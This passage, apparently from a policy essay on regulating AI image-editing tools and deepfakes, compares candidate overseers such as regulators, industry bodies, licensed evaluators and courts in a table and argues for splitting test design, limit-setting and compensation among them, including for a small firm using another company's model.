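| Public regulator | Medium | High | Medium | High if the law covers small products | High | Medium, through public comment |
| Industry-funded body | High | Low | High | Low below the frontier | Low until review is mandatory | Low |
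| Licensed private evaluators | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium, through the state | Low |
| European co-regulation | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High where the law refers to the standard | Low |
| Courts | Low, but experts can testify | High | Low | Medium, if there is a defendant to sue | High, after harm | High |
| International framework | Medium | Medium | Low | High on paper | Low | Low |

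No candidate does everything well, but each is suited to some part of the decision. Private evaluators and technical bodies are best at designing the test and repeating it with every model update. A public authority is better suited to setting the limit, because it can hear from artists and people depicted in fakes, give reasons and answer to a court. Courts can award compensation to people the limit fails to protect and bring out evidence that a test missed.

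This division would also help with models supplied by another company. If the authority applied its limit to the finished editor, the 12-person firm would have to pass the test no matter who trained the model. The firm could refuse to use a model whose developer would not share its results. A small firm might struggle to pay for repeated tests, so the authority could provide a free automated test, which would cost far less than examining every model before release.
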